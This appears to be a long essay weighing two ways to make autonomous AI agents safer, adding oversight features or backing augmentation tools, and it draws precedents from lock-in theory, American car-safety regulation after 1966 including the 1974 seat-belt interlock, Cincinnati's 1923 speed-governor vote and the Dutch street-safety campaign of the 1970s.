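# Making autonomous AI agents safer from inside or backing rival designs: two strategies and their precedents

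## Two ways to make a dominant technology safer

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a goal, then plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person directing each one. A user can tell an agent to repair a program, book a trip or clear out an archive, and it will open files, run commands and send messages until it finishes or fails. This saves labour, but it also means that a mistake can have wide effects before anybody notices.

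People who worry about such mistakes have two broad strategies. Shaping from inside means accepting the dominant design and adding safety features, such as requests for approval, planned stops and plans that a person can read. Contesting means trying to reduce that design's share or reach, by restricting where people may use it or by backing a rival. For agents, the obvious rival is augmentation, in which AI strengthens a person who keeps doing and directing the work.

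Suppose a foundation has two million dollars to spend on AI agent safety this year. It could pay a team to improve the approval requests in a popular agent. The improvement might reach a great many people within months, but the rest of the product would stay the same. Or it could fund software that helps accountants or programmers do their own work better, which would start with almost no users and might never find many. Which option does more good depends on how hard the dominant design is to displace and how much protection the added features give in practice. Most of the theory about displacing a dominant design comes from research on energy and climate, where people have argued for decades over whether to clean up fossil fuels or replace them.

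### Four oversight features and one alternative

An oversight feature lets a person see, approve, stop or undo what an automated system does. Four of these features matter most for agents, and a hypothetical job shows how they differ. A company tells an agent to clean up its shared drive of 40,000 files by removing duplicates, archiving closed projects and deleting whatever is out of date.

An agent that makes a readable plan first lists the steps it expects to take, and the company's records manager can strike out a step before the agent acts. This takes her one careful reading. However, the agent may depart from the plan if it reaches a folder that fits none of the steps.

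A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. If an agent requests approval to delete each of 6,000 files, an employee who spends five seconds on each request will need more than eight hours. Nearly all the requests will be harmless, so the employee will become less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue.

A pause is a planned stop at which the agent waits for human judgement, and its value depends almost entirely on where the designer puts it. Here it might come after the agent has sorted the files but before it deletes any, so that the records manager can judge a whole stage of the work at once.

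A saved state is a stored version of the work that a person can return to after an error, such as the previous evening's copy of the drive. It works even if nobody saw the error coming, but it cannot recall a confidential contract that the agent has already emailed to a client. Software companies often use "checkpoint" for both pauses and saved states, which is confusing because a pause can prevent harm, while a saved state can only repair it.

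Under augmentation, the records manager cleans up the drive herself. Software finds probable duplicates, shows where two versions of a contract differ and suggests which retention rule applies, but she decides what to delete and deletes it. She will probably take longer, but she will know afterwards what she deleted and why. The line between the two designs is blurry, because an agent that pauses before every decision comes close to being an assistant. If the records manager accepts every suggestion without reading it, the software is also effectively making the decisions, as an agent would.

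### How an early lead becomes lock-in

Lock-in occurs when accumulated investment, habits and complementary products make it hard to switch from a dominant design, even to a better one. The economic historian Paul David and the economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its modern form in the 1980s. David's 1985 article used the QWERTY keyboard as its example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew it.

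Arthur called the general pattern increasing returns to adoption. *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation* (Foxon, 2002) lists the four sources that Arthur identified. Scale economies spread fixed costs over more units. Learning effects improve a product, or make it cheaper, as makers and users gain experience. Through adaptive expectations, buyers and producers grow more confident in a design that others have already tried. Network economies arise when people benefit from using what others use, as with telephones. In an earlier list, Arthur also included complementary technologies, which other firms develop for whatever design is already common.

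Arthur's 1989 model of two competing technologies showed how these returns can turn small, nearly random early differences into complete dominance by one technology. In an invented example based loosely on that model, firms arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Half of the firms value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each earlier adoption of a design adds 1 to its value for every firm. Each firm takes the design that is worth more to it when it arrives, and breaks ties by its initial preference.

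At first each firm follows its own leaning. If more A-leaning firms happen to arrive early, so that A has 12 adopters and B has 7, the next B-leaning firm values A at 6 + 12 = 18 and B at 10 + 7 = 17, and takes A. Every later firm also takes A, whichever way it leans, because A's lead can now only grow. Once either design leads by five, all later firms choose it. If each new firm is equally likely to lean either way, one design reaches that lead after 25 adoptions on average. Each design starts with an even chance of winning, but a lead of one adoption raises A's chance to 60 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 80.

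The better design can lose. If each adoption of B adds 2 instead of 1, a hundred adoptions of B would leave both kinds of firm far better off than a hundred adoptions of A. But there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five firms all lean towards A. The sixth then finds A worth at least 11 and B worth at most 10, so it and every later firm choose A.

For a funder, the most useful part of the example is how much it costs to contest A's lead. In the version where both designs gain 1 per adoption, a payment of just over 1 brings the next B-leaning firm back to B when A leads by 5. When A leads by 50, the payment has to exceed 46.

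Real lock-in is looser than in the model, where no regulator or newcomer interferes and the returns never run out. In *The Oxymoron of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, Asayama (2021) follows Gregory Unruh, who coined the term "carbon lock-in", in treating lock-in as persistent but not permanent. He adds that lock-in favours the status quo without being good or bad in itself. Lock-in can therefore help those shaping a technology from inside, because a safety feature that becomes part of the standard design gets the same protection as the rest of it.

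Real lock-in goes deeper than the model in other respects. The economic historian Douglass North argued, in Foxon's summary, that laws, contracts and conventions also show increasing returns, and so become fixed around the technology they developed with. Könnölä, Unruh and Carrillo-Hermosilla (2004), in *Prospective Voluntary Agreements to Escape Carbon Lock-in*, write that governments help keep such a system going by extending roads and power grids for safety and universal service. They add that people often discover a technology's harms only after the system around it is well established, when change is most expensive. Escape then often takes an outside shock, such as a crisis, a technical breakthrough or a social movement.

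### Whether agents have reached that point

Companies sell agents for programming, customer service and office work, and people disagree about whether the design is already locked in. Counting users would not settle this, because lock-in depends on how hard it is to leave. In the invented example, a lead of four can still be reversed but a lead of five cannot, even though the two totals look much the same.

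The argument for lock-in rests on the sources Arthur identified. Firms connect agents to their internal systems, outside developers build tools for agents to operate, staff learn to delegate, and managers plan budgets on the expectation that delegation will continue. This raises the value of the next agent and does little for a tool designed for a person to do the work. But much of the heavy investment serves both designs, since the same models and data centres can run an agent or an assistant. Asayama considers coal plants particularly hard to retire because they are costly to build and cheap to run for decades, whereas a company that rents an agent by the month has sunk far less money into it.

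Part of the disagreement is about time. Asayama notes that whether a system counts as locked in depends on how soon one thinks the change should come. Two observers who agree on every fact about agents can still disagree about whether they are locked in, if one wants the alternative in place within two years and the other would be content with fifteen.

### Where the two strategies sit among kinds of change

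Könnölä and colleagues distinguish continuity changes, which improve or add components but preserve a technology's overall architecture, from discontinuity changes, which replace the existing system. The standard continuity change in environmental policy is the "end-of-pipe" device, which captures pollution at the end of a process without changing the process. They report that continuity changes account for 70 to 90 per cent of spending on environmental technology. They doubt that such changes can do enough for the climate, where they estimate that industrialised countries need to cut carbon dioxide emissions by nearly 90 per cent.

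*Resources, Capabilities and Competences for Eco-Innovation* (del Río, Carrillo-Hermosilla and colleagues, 2016) gives a finer scale of component addition, sub-system change and system change. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of change | In pollution control | In the file clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Component addition | A filter on a power station's chimney | A permission prompt before each deletion |
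| Sub-system change | A boiler that burns less coal | An agent that can move files to a holding folder but cannot delete them |
| System change | Wind power in place of the station | Staff do the clean-up with AI help |

Shaping from inside covers the first two rows, and backing augmentation belongs in the third. The middle row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Taking away an agent's power to delete still leaves an agent, but it removes a danger that a prompt relies on somebody to notice.

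Geels and Turnheim (2022), two scholars of technological transitions, offer a different classification in the *Introduction* to *The Great Reconfiguration*, with three views of how economies could cut carbon emissions. Reformists expect research funding, subsidies and carbon prices to help new technologies replace old components, while the rest of the system stays much the same. Revolutionaries want an overhaul of deep structures such as capitalism or consumer culture. Geels and Turnheim find the reformist view too thin on politics and habits, and the revolutionary view too abstract to explain why, for instance, emissions have fallen more in electricity than in heating. Their own view, reconfiguration, follows changes in many elements at once and in the links between them.

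The distinction between shaping and contesting does not match the one between reform and revolution. A grant for augmentation software that leaves job descriptions, budgets and liability untouched is reform by this definition, as is a subsidy for solar panels, because it swaps one technical component for another. A rule that a named employee must answer for everything an agent deletes changes the organisation around the software but not the software itself. In *Conceptualising Socio-Technical System Reconfiguration*, the second chapter of their book, Geels and Turnheim (2022) name four ways an existing system can change: people can improve its components, replace some of them, extend the links between them, or replace components and rearrange the links together. Only the last, which they call architectural reshaping, would alter who does the work and who answers for it.

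Mixtures of the two strategies are common, and some of them backfire. Asayama's main example is carbon capture, which its advocates presented as a way to buy time for the move to renewable energy by fitting existing coal plants with equipment that traps their carbon dioxide. Capture needs pipelines and storage sites that require large investments and take a long time to build, so adding it makes the fossil system larger and harder to leave. Asayama notes that this need not be bad if the capture works. The serious danger is that companies will build new plants on the promise of capture equipment that never arrives. The parallel for agents would be a company that gives an agent access to its contracts this year because the vendor has promised to add proper pauses next year.

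A partial fix can help and still delay a better one. Since 2006 Ontario has built or contracted more than 9,000 megawatts of gas-fired power, according to the World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline*, an expert commentary. Gas may emit less than the coal it replaces, but the plants should last about 30 years, and their owners have a strong incentive to defend them. The commentary is more hopeful about German solar power. Public money protected it from the electricity market while the technology improved, and the manufacturers and installers that benefited then defended the policy. Supporting a rival was still not enough, because established energy firms pushed for rules that favoured their own plants, and the commentary concludes that governments should pair such support with a planned decline of the incumbent. Its cases are selected to illustrate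 an argument, so they show that these sequences can happen but not how often. A single company can mix approaches on a small scale, for example by having an agent clear the duplicates while people handle the contracts.

### Coverage, use and effectiveness

A chimney filter, a permission prompt and a rival design can all be compared by their coverage, use and effectiveness. Coverage is the share of systems that have a safety feature, use is the share of occasions on which people use it, and effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents when they do. Seat belts, for example, don't protect people if cars lack them, if drivers don't wear them, or if they tear in a crash. The overall reduction in harm is the product of the three shares, so it is small if any one of them is low.

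In the file clean-up, coverage is how many companies have permission prompts switched on for their agents. Use is whether the employee reads a prompt before approving it. Effectiveness is whether a careful reader could tell from the prompt that a deletion would do damage. Often she could not, because a folder called "old tax" may hold the only copy of something the company must keep by law.

For augmentation, coverage becomes the share of the work for which a suitable tool exists. Use is the share of that work in which people choose the tool and still make the decisions themselves. Effectiveness is how much less harm results than if an agent had done the job.

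The comparison must also specify whether it counts harm per task or in total. If better oversight features halve the errors in each clean-up, and reassured companies then run three times as many clean-ups, each one is safer but total errors rise by half.

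## American car safety after 1966

By the mid-1960s the car was the dominant form of transport in the United States. Americans drove 662 billion miles in cars and light trucks in 1960, the federal government had been funding Interstate highways since 1956, and new suburbs were impractical without a car. Earlier attempts to limit cars, such as a 1923 campaign in Cincinnati, had failed. People who worried about road deaths therefore worked mainly on making vehicles safer, and their work is one of the longest and best-measured examples of shaping a dominant technology from inside.

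### From selling safety to requiring it

Ford promoted safety in selling its 1956 models, which came with a deep-dished steering wheel and stronger door latches. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and much of Detroit concluded that safety does not sell. One season against a strong competitor is thin evidence for that conclusion, but the belief lasted. Ed Bobit (1973), who edited a trade magazine for fleet managers, still remembered that "virtually nobody bought" Ford's belts. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the federal road safety agency, estimates that the average car on the road in 1960 was only 0.4 per cent less deadly than the average car in 1955, given the same drivers and roads.

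In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The book attacked the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair and the wider car industry, which blamed drivers for crashes and largely ignored how car interiors injured people. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. The publicity helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass Congress, and it became law on 9 September 1966.

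The Act empowered a federal agency, soon known as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to issue safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and state its requirement in objective terms. The agency could therefore limit how far a steering column moved in a crash test and leave its design to the maker. The first standards took effect in 1968 and included rules for seat belts, steering columns, door locks and brakes. Nearly all of them required makers to add or improve a component.

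### The 1974 ignition interlock

Every new car now had belts, but few people wore them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for NHTSA, reported that before the 1972 model year, about one in five occupants who had lap belts available used them, and one in twenty who had shoulder belts available used those.

From January 1972, NHTSA let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a seat-belt warning. Passive restraints, such as air bags, protect people who do nothing. The warning was a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted when the car went into gear. Almost all carmakers chose the warning. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

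When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA ordered a stricter stopgap, requiring an ignition interlock in cars built from 15 August 1973. A sensor detected when someone sat in a front seat, and a logic circuit kept the starter motor from turning until that person latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. The person had to do this after sitting down, so a belt left buckled behind the seat no longer let the car start.

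NHTSA did little testing beforehand. The historical chapter of the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) mentions only one earlier agency-funded study, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with an interlock, about 50 per cent in cars with either of two buzzer systems, and 23 per cent in cars with neither an interlock nor a buzzer. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The study was bound to understate how often people would do so, since few people tamper with a car they must return the next day.

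Drivers wore belts much more often in cars with interlocks than in cars with buzzers. For *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, Robertson (1975) sent observers to 138 sites in and around six cities. Drivers wore belts in 59 per cent of the 1974 models with interlocks, against 28 per cent of the 1973 models with buzzers. In a second study, covering 19 cities, the figures were 67 and 28 per cent. The interlock probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 1974 cars also had a better belt, with the shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap strap and a reel that let the wearer lean forward.

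The gains then shrank, and Westefeld and Phillips report that the share of people in the front seats of 1974 models who wore both belts fell from 64 per cent in February 1974 to 41 per cent by November. A third of the drivers they telephoned said that someone had disabled the interlock on their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13 per cent got round it, for instance by starting the engine before sitting down. Some had good reason, since one in five had experienced a malfunction, most often a car that would not start after the driver had buckled up. NHTSA had no power over owners who disabled or bypassed the interlock. In February 1974 it took the position that dealers could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale, but even the wider ban that it supported would have exempted owners (NHTSA 1974). Companies also offered owners devices to defeat the interlock.

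Despite this tampering, the interlock was still getting many people to wear seat belts when Congress abolished it. In the last two months of 1974, 41 per cent of people in 1974 models wore both belts, against 5 per cent in 1973 models. However, 59 per cent of drivers disliked the system and only 36 per cent liked it. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, told Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the 1973 purge at the Justice Department during Watergate.

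The ban became law on 27 October 1974, as part of an act that also made carmakers repair safety defects free of charge. NHTSA could no longer require interlocks or accept them as a way of meeting its standards, and Congress limited belt buzzers to eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Richard Dyson, an NHTSA lawyer, explained in a 1975 letter that carmakers could still fit interlocks voluntarily.

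The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that duration. A 1976 NHTSA study tested various reminders in 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport. Of drivers with the eight-second version, 13.1 per cent wore lap and shoulder belts as they left, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. The difference was not statistically significant, yet the four-to-eight-second reminder remained the federal minimum for half a century.

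Better options lay between a block and a brief chime. A research review, *Increasing seat belt use in the United States* (2023), describes an experiment with drivers whom police had cited for not wearing belts. Each drove for a week with an intermittent reminder and for another week with a stronger system. Belt use rose by 30 per cent with a 100-second reminder, by 34 per cent with a continuous one, and by 33 per cent with an interlock that limited the car to 24 kilometres an hour. The interlock was no more effective than the long reminders, and 44 per cent of drivers with the interlock got round it, compared with 21 per cent of those with the long reminders.

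Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012, but federal law still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock (U.S. Code, *Nonuse of safety belts*). In January 2025 the agency adopted a rule requiring longer reminders, starting with front seats in September 2026, and it expects them to save about 50 lives a year. Its April 2026 interim rule, *Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (NHTSA 2026), delayed the compliance dates.

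An AI agent that stops until somebody answers a permission prompt works much like the interlock. It may interrupt careful people for no reason, and it gives everyone a motive to disable the prompts.

### Air bags and seat-belt laws

Air bags work without any action by the driver, but they cost more than belts and carmakers resisted them. In 1977 NHTSA again ordered passive restraints. Carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. Buyers worried that such a belt could trap them in a burning car, so carmakers added a release latch, which also let anyone detach the belt and leave it that way.

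The Reagan administration rescinded the order in 1981, arguing that owners would detach the belts and the rule might achieve little. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring air bags instead. The Court sent the question back to the agency without ordering air bags.

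Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, responded in 1984 by requiring carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year and fit it in every car by 1990. She would consider dropping the requirement if, by April 1989, two-thirds of the population lived under state laws that made wearing seat belts compulsory. Carmakers now had a reason to campaign for such laws. They founded a lobby group, Traffic Safety Now, and senior executives, including Lee Iacocca of Chrysler, pressed state legislators in person.

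The lobbying produced many belt laws, but carmakers still had to comply with the rule. Some states refused on principle to pass one, and others passed laws too weak to count because fines were low or police could ticket only drivers they had stopped for something else. Automatic belts also disappointed. The most common kind moved only the shoulder strap, so people who forgot to fasten the separate lap belt could slide out underneath in a crash. Carmakers switched to air bags, which a 1991 law then required. As Mashaw told Roos, the country ended up with both air bags and belt laws.

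State seat belt laws changed behaviour more than any device had. In the early 1980s only 14 per cent of Americans regularly wore belts. New York passed the first state law, and within a year officials there reported 70 per cent use. By 2002 use had reached 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver simply for being unbelted, and 69 per cent elsewhere. Kahane tracks the risk of death that vehicles themselves contribute, year by year from 1955. That risk falls gradually as old cars leave the road, with one abrupt drop between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to buckle belts that had been in their cars for years.

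### Coverage, use and effectiveness of the seat belt

All new cars have had seat belts since 1968, so coverage has been nearly complete for decades. Effectiveness has also been fairly stable. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent in a car and 60 per cent in a light truck. Nearly all the variation comes from how many people wear their belts. The table multiplies coverage, effectiveness and use, assuming 100 per cent coverage throughout and using the 45 per cent figure for cars.

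| Occupants | Use | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 models with buzzer, late 1974 | 5% | 2% |
| 1974 models with interlock, February 1974 | 64% | 29% |
| 1974 models with interlock, November 1974 | 41% | 18% |
| All vehicles, early 1980s | 14% | 6% |
| All vehicles, 2020 | 90% | 41% |

These products are rough, and for recent years they overstate the belt's benefit. Observers saw 90.3 per cent of front-seat occupants wearing belts in 2020. But *Increasing seat belt use in the United States* reports that in that year's fatal crashes, only 49 per cent of the occupants whose belt use investigators could establish had been restrained. Part of the gap arises because belts keep some crashes from becoming fatal. But drunk, fast and careless drivers are also the most likely to leave the belt off, so average use overstates use where it matters most. The same could easily happen with oversight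 features for AI agents, if the users who switch them off are the ones who give agents the riskiest work.

### NHTSA's estimate for 1968 to 2019

In December 2024 NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths, 49 million non-fatal injuries and damage to 65 million vehicles between 1968 and 2019 (*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*).

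The method begins with evaluations of single features. Since 1975, the agency has conducted them by comparing vehicles built just before and just after a feature was introduced. Some features fell short, such as antilock brakes, which prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

Kahane combines the evaluations in an example that starts with 1,000 drivers of cars with 1960 technology who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles. A steering column that absorbs energy cuts deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts cut the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510, and air bags cut those by 25.3 per cent, to 381. NHTSA applies this calculation in reverse to real records, inferring that for every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all three features, the features saved 619 others.

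The total depends heavily on which safety measures are counted. Jensen (2018), in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, reports an estimate of about 5.8 million deaths averted from 1968 to 2015, nearly seven times NHTSA's figure. The larger estimate covers all traffic-safety measures, including the enforcement of drink-driving laws.

In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards), Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) compare the safety equipment in new cars with what was standard in 1965. By 2019 the average new car had $2,428 more of it, which added 239 pounds and so increased fuel use. The added equipment and fuel cost $1.05 trillion over the 52 years, in 2019 dollars. They estimate the benefits at $17.3 trillion, mostly the value they assign to longer life and better health. Avoided economic losses, such as medical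 bills, lost work and damaged property, account for $3.7 trillion of this, three and a half times the costs.

Carmakers would have installed some of this equipment anyway, so Simons and colleagues split the totals. Their baseline for each standard is the last model year already in production on the 1 September before NHTSA proposed it. They count the share of vehicles that had the feature in that year as voluntary in every later year, and credit everything above that share to regulation. If 30 per cent of cars had a feature in the baseline year and 100 per cent had it two years later, they count 30 points as voluntary and credit 70 to the standard.

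| Billions of 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Owed to regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 464 | 586 | 1,050 |
| Benefits | 6,423 | 10,888 | 17,311 |
| Net benefits | 5,959 | 10,302 | 16,261 |

Regulation accounts for 56 per cent of the costs and 63 per cent of the net benefits. The frozen baseline probably overstates regulation's share, because it assumes that a feature would never have spread any further without a rule. Other choices understate it. The method counts equipment installed before a rule as voluntary, though makers may have installed it because they expected a rule or wanted to do well in the crash ratings that the government began to publish in the late 1970s. In its announcement, NHTSA credits the whole $17.3 trillion to its standards.

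The accounts also leave out most of the cost of getting people to buckle up, such as media campaigns, but include the lives saved as a result. This matters to anyone hoping to copy the success, because the car standards put belts in cars, but state legislatures and police then did much of the work of getting people to wear them.

### Whether safer cars invite riskier driving

NHTSA's method takes crashes as they occurred, so it cannot detect whether safer cars caused more crashes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that they did. He reasoned that drivers accept some danger in return for getting somewhere sooner, so if crashes become less deadly, people will drive faster or less carefully.

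Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the standards and used it to predict the death rate without them. The actual rate was close to the prediction. He concluded that the standards had saved no lives on balance, because crashes had become more survivable for occupants but also more frequent, and more of the victims were pedestrians. Economists now call this kind of offset the Peltzman effect.

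Several researchers challenged the model. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber found that reasonable changes to its specification turned the null result into a substantial saving of lives. Robertson, who had measured the effect of the interlock, compared cars built under the standards with older cars and found fewer deaths among occupants without a matching rise among pedestrians. States later adopted belt laws at different times, which allowed a cleaner test. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used that variation in a 2003 paper and found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than NHTSA assumed. They found no significant sign of more careless driving.

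The idea that extra crashes fully offset the benefit of safer cars was easier to believe in 1975 than it is now. In Kahane's example, the improved steering column alone cuts deaths by 12.1 per cent, which 14 per cent more crashes would cancel. With belts and air bags added, drivers would need to have more than two and a half times as many of these crashes to cancel the whole benefit. A partial offset remains possible, and it would most harm people whom air bags don't protect.

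### People outside the car, and the miles driven

About 99 per cent of the lives saved in Kahane's estimate are those of people in cars and light trucks. Pedestrians gain a little from better brakes, and automatic braking may add more. But US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022, while cars kept getting safer for their occupants.

Carmakers can reduce pedestrians' head injuries by designing bonnets that give way on impact, and many countries have adopted a global regulation that tests for this. The United States has no such requirement. In September 2024 NHTSA (2024) proposed one, Standard No. 228, with additions for pickups and large SUVs, and expected it to save 67 lives a year. By February 2026 the agency had not issued a final rule.

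NHTSA also decided to publish which new vehicles meet a minimum level of pedestrian protection, beginning with the 2026 model year, but in September 2025 it delayed the start to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025). This may achieve less than the ratings for occupants did, because ratings work by influencing buyers, and pedestrian protection mainly benefits other people. AI agents raise the same difficulty when the harm falls on an outsider, such as a client whose confidential contract an agent has sent to the wrong address.

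Safety standards can also entrench the design they regulate. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that comments to NHTSA identified rules on manual controls as a possible obstacle to driverless vehicles, because those rules are based on a human driver being present.

The standards did not address how much people drive. Kahane reports that deaths per mile among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. He credits vehicle technology with a 56 per cent cut in risk, and everything else, including better roads, better medicine and an older population of drivers, with a further 57 per cent cut in what remained. But miles driven quadrupled, from 662 billion to 2,653 billion, so annual deaths fell only from 28,183 to 21,696. At the 2012 death rate, the 1960 mileage would have led to about 5,400 deaths. The extra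 miles took people to jobs, shops and relatives, but they also offset most of the reduction in deaths that safer travel could have brought.

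## Limiting the car itself: Cincinnati in 1923 and the Netherlands from 1972

Federal standards for American cars did not limit where or how fast people drove. Two campaigns tried to impose such limits. The first, in Cincinnati, lost badly at a time when cars were still fairly new to the city. A Dutch campaign half a century later, when cars were already coming to dominate, helped change most of the country's city streets.

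### The Cincinnati speed-governor vote

Before 1920, Americans crossed city streets wherever they liked, and their children played in them. When a driver hit a pedestrian, judges and juries usually sided with the pedestrian, as Norton (2007) shows in the history *Street Rivals*. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

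Cities set low speed limits that the police could hardly enforce. From 1917, Cincinnati's limits were 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential districts, and Cincinnati Magazine reports that drivers generally ignored them. In June 1922 a small committee chaired by an attorney announced a petition to require a governor on every car in the city, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed it, and the proposal went to a vote in November 1923.

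A governor was an added component, like a seat belt, but it would have taken away much of what made a car worth having, because people bought cars largely for being faster than horses and more flexible than streetcars. The local car trade treated it as an attack on the car itself.

The committee's only donor was Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car eight years earlier. He gave its entire budget of $1,392.66. The opposing committee raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 individuals and companies. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all joined the opposition. Estate agents predicted that property values would plummet. Opponents warned in full-page advertisements that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because visitors' cars would need governors too. Voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012.

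Money was probably not the only reason the ordinance failed. Three people had signed the petition for every one who voted yes, but signing committed them to nothing, whereas the ordinance would have required them to alter their own cars. Some of the objections were sound. A governor could not slow a car coasting downhill in neutral, and a single city could not easily regulate equipment on cars that came from everywhere. Congress avoided the second problem in 1966 by regulating new cars nationwide.

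With one donor and a few volunteers, the committee could get a radical limit onto the ballot, but it lost supporters during a hostile campaign and had almost no civic organisations on its side. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs wanted cities to require governors and 161 did not, but the supportive chiefs were scattered across the country and were no help in a Cincinnati election.

Lock-in theory implies that the best time to contest a design is early, while its lead is small. Cincinnati's campaigners acted early but still lost by more than six to one, partly because the car's backers were already much better organised than its critics. The city recorded 103 car deaths in the year of the vote and 201 in 1934.

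### How the car industry redefined the street

The petition frightened the car trade, which called itself "motordom". In Norton's account, it did more than any other event to convince dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

One of their tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Drivers were using the insult by 1909, and safety campaigns taught it to the public around 1920. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a parade in New York a slow Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker.

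After the Cincinnati vote, the car industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, gave reporters its own forms for recording crashes. It then decided who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the papers. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had said that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents before the first completed forms came back. Norton searched five large newspapers for "jaywalker" and related words and found 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

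Los Angeles turned the new idea of the street into law. A traffic commission headed by a Studebaker salesman hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to write an ordinance. The ordinance confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks from January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the rules. Instead of fining offenders, the police at first mostly blew whistles at them so that bystanders would laugh. The ordinance became a model for cities across the country.

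Norton's evidence is strongest on what the industry intended and did. How many minds the industry changed is harder to establish. Some historians, such as Scott Bottles, hold that the public simply chose the car, and pedestrians had good reason to get out of a fast car's way, whatever newspapers called them. The Cincinnati result fits either view. By 1930, though, most people accepted that streets were chiefly for motor traffic, so anyone who wanted to slow cars down had to overcome that assumption as well as drivers' opposition. If Norton is right, a failed attempt to limit the car helped to entrench it. Advocates who put a weak proposal against AI agents to a public vote could help the makers of agents in the same way.

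### The Dutch campaign

In the 1960s the Netherlands looked set to follow the United States in turning to cars. Many Dutch people had travelled mainly by bicycle in the 1920s and 1930s. But according to *De Fiets is Niets*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, the number of cars quadrupled between 1960 and 1970 and cycling fell steeply. An American engineer working for the Dutch car lobby proposed filling in one of Amsterdam's canals to build a six-lane highway.

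Road deaths rose with traffic. More than 3,300 people died in 1971, including more than 400 children, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The police count peaked at 3,264 in 1972. Wesemann (1982) analyses that count in *De ontwikkeling van de verkeersonveiligheid in Nederland*, a report from the Dutch road-safety institute.

In October 1971 a speeding driver killed six-year-old Simone Langenhoff as she cycled to school. Her father, the journalist Vic Langenhoff, later wrote a newspaper article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" (stop the child murder). He initially wanted to protect children by taking them off the road and busing them to school. More experienced campaigners then contacted him, and they agreed to reduce the danger at its source, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Origins of Holland's 'Stop Murdering Children' Street Safety Movement*. Parents formed a group named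 after the headline, with 23-year-old Maartje van Putten as president, and its members blocked roads to demand safer streets.

The group had allies that Cincinnati's committee had lacked. Wealthy preservationists wanted to save Amsterdam's old neighbourhoods, and the Provos, anarchists who had won seats on the city council, wanted cars out of the centre. In 1972 a research group estimated that building the roads so many cars would need would cost billions of dollars, which made cost an argument for bicycles and public transport. The oil crisis followed in late 1973, and the government banned private cars on a series of Sundays to save fuel. People picnicked on empty motorways, and bicycle shops sold out.

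Towns changed their streets piece by piece. In a woonerf, or "living street", bends and trees slow drivers to about walking pace, and pedestrians can use the whole street. Some towns made parking in the centre expensive or banned cars there, and The Hague, Tilburg and Delft experimented with cycle paths. The Dutch Cyclists' Union, founded in 1975, surveyed its members about dangerous crossings and narrow lanes, then wrote a design manual in a style that traffic engineers would recognise. The government published its own version in 1993.

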